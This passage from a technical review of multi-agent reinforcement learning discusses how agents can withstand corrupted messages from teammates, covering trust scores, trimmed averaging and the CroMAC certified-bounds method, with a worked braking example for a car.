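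Each vote records only whether a deviation exceeds the tolerance, so ten small deviations in the same direction count the same as ten in random directions. Momentum in training preserves the direction because it averages the messages themselves. A trust score based on each sender's average signed deviation could do the same at run time. Like any such test, it would take time to detect a shift and could penalise honest senders whose messages consistently differ from the others.

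Trimming also discards many of the values in small groups. For a corrupted share of 15%, the recommended setting removes 30% of the values from each end. With six neighbours, this rounds up to two values at each end, so the receiver averages only the remaining two. In simulations, the whole system maintained its data throughput until about 19% of participants were corrupted, which matches the theoretical limit. The system coordinates transmission power rather than learned actions, so these results are weak evidence about a team's return.

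### Certified bounds on action values

An agent might also learn to make decisions that small errors can't change. Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) object in *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* that subset voting protects a team only if most messages are untouched. Their method, CroMAC, is designed for an attacker who can alter every message but can change each number in a message by at most ε.

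During training, the true state of the environment is available, and CroMAC uses it in three steps:

1. It encodes the state as a short vector and allows each number in the vector to vary within an interval proportional to ε.
2. It passes these intervals through the network that estimates action values. This gives a lower and an upper bound for each value, and training reduces the overlap between the bounds of different actions.
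3. It trains a second encoder to produce nearly the same vector from the agents' messages, so that agents can act without seeing the full state.

The second encoder treats each message as a partial view of the state and gives more weight to messages with lower estimated variance. If one message implies a value of 10 with a variance of 4 and another implies 16 with a variance of 1, the combined estimate is 14.8.

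The bounds guarantee that an error won't change the decision if the decision margin is large enough. The car values braking at 5.0 and driving on at 4.4, and each value changes by at most 0.5 per metre of error. With an error of 0.5 metres, braking is worth at least 4.75 and driving on at most 4.65, so the decision can't change. With an error of 1 metre, braking could be worth as little as 4.5 and driving on as much as 4.9, so the agent has no guarantee, although braking may still be the better choice.

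Yuan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks or maps, including foraging, a traffic junction and StarCraft battles, and report that it matched or outperformed several alternatives. The attacker used the network's gradients to alter messages while keeping them within ε of the true ones.

A shifted message can stay within the team's spread and still differ from its sender's honest message by much more than ε. Suppose the car averages eight position reports with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A corrupted sender whose true report would be 2 metres below the average instead sends one 1 metre above it, a change of 3 metres. To cover this, ε has to be 3 metres, and the guarantee must allow for all eight reports moving by 3 metres together. The car's decision can withstand an error of only 0.6 metres, so it would get no guarantee. Yet one corrupted sender moves the average by only 3/8 of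 a metre, which isn't enough to change the decision.
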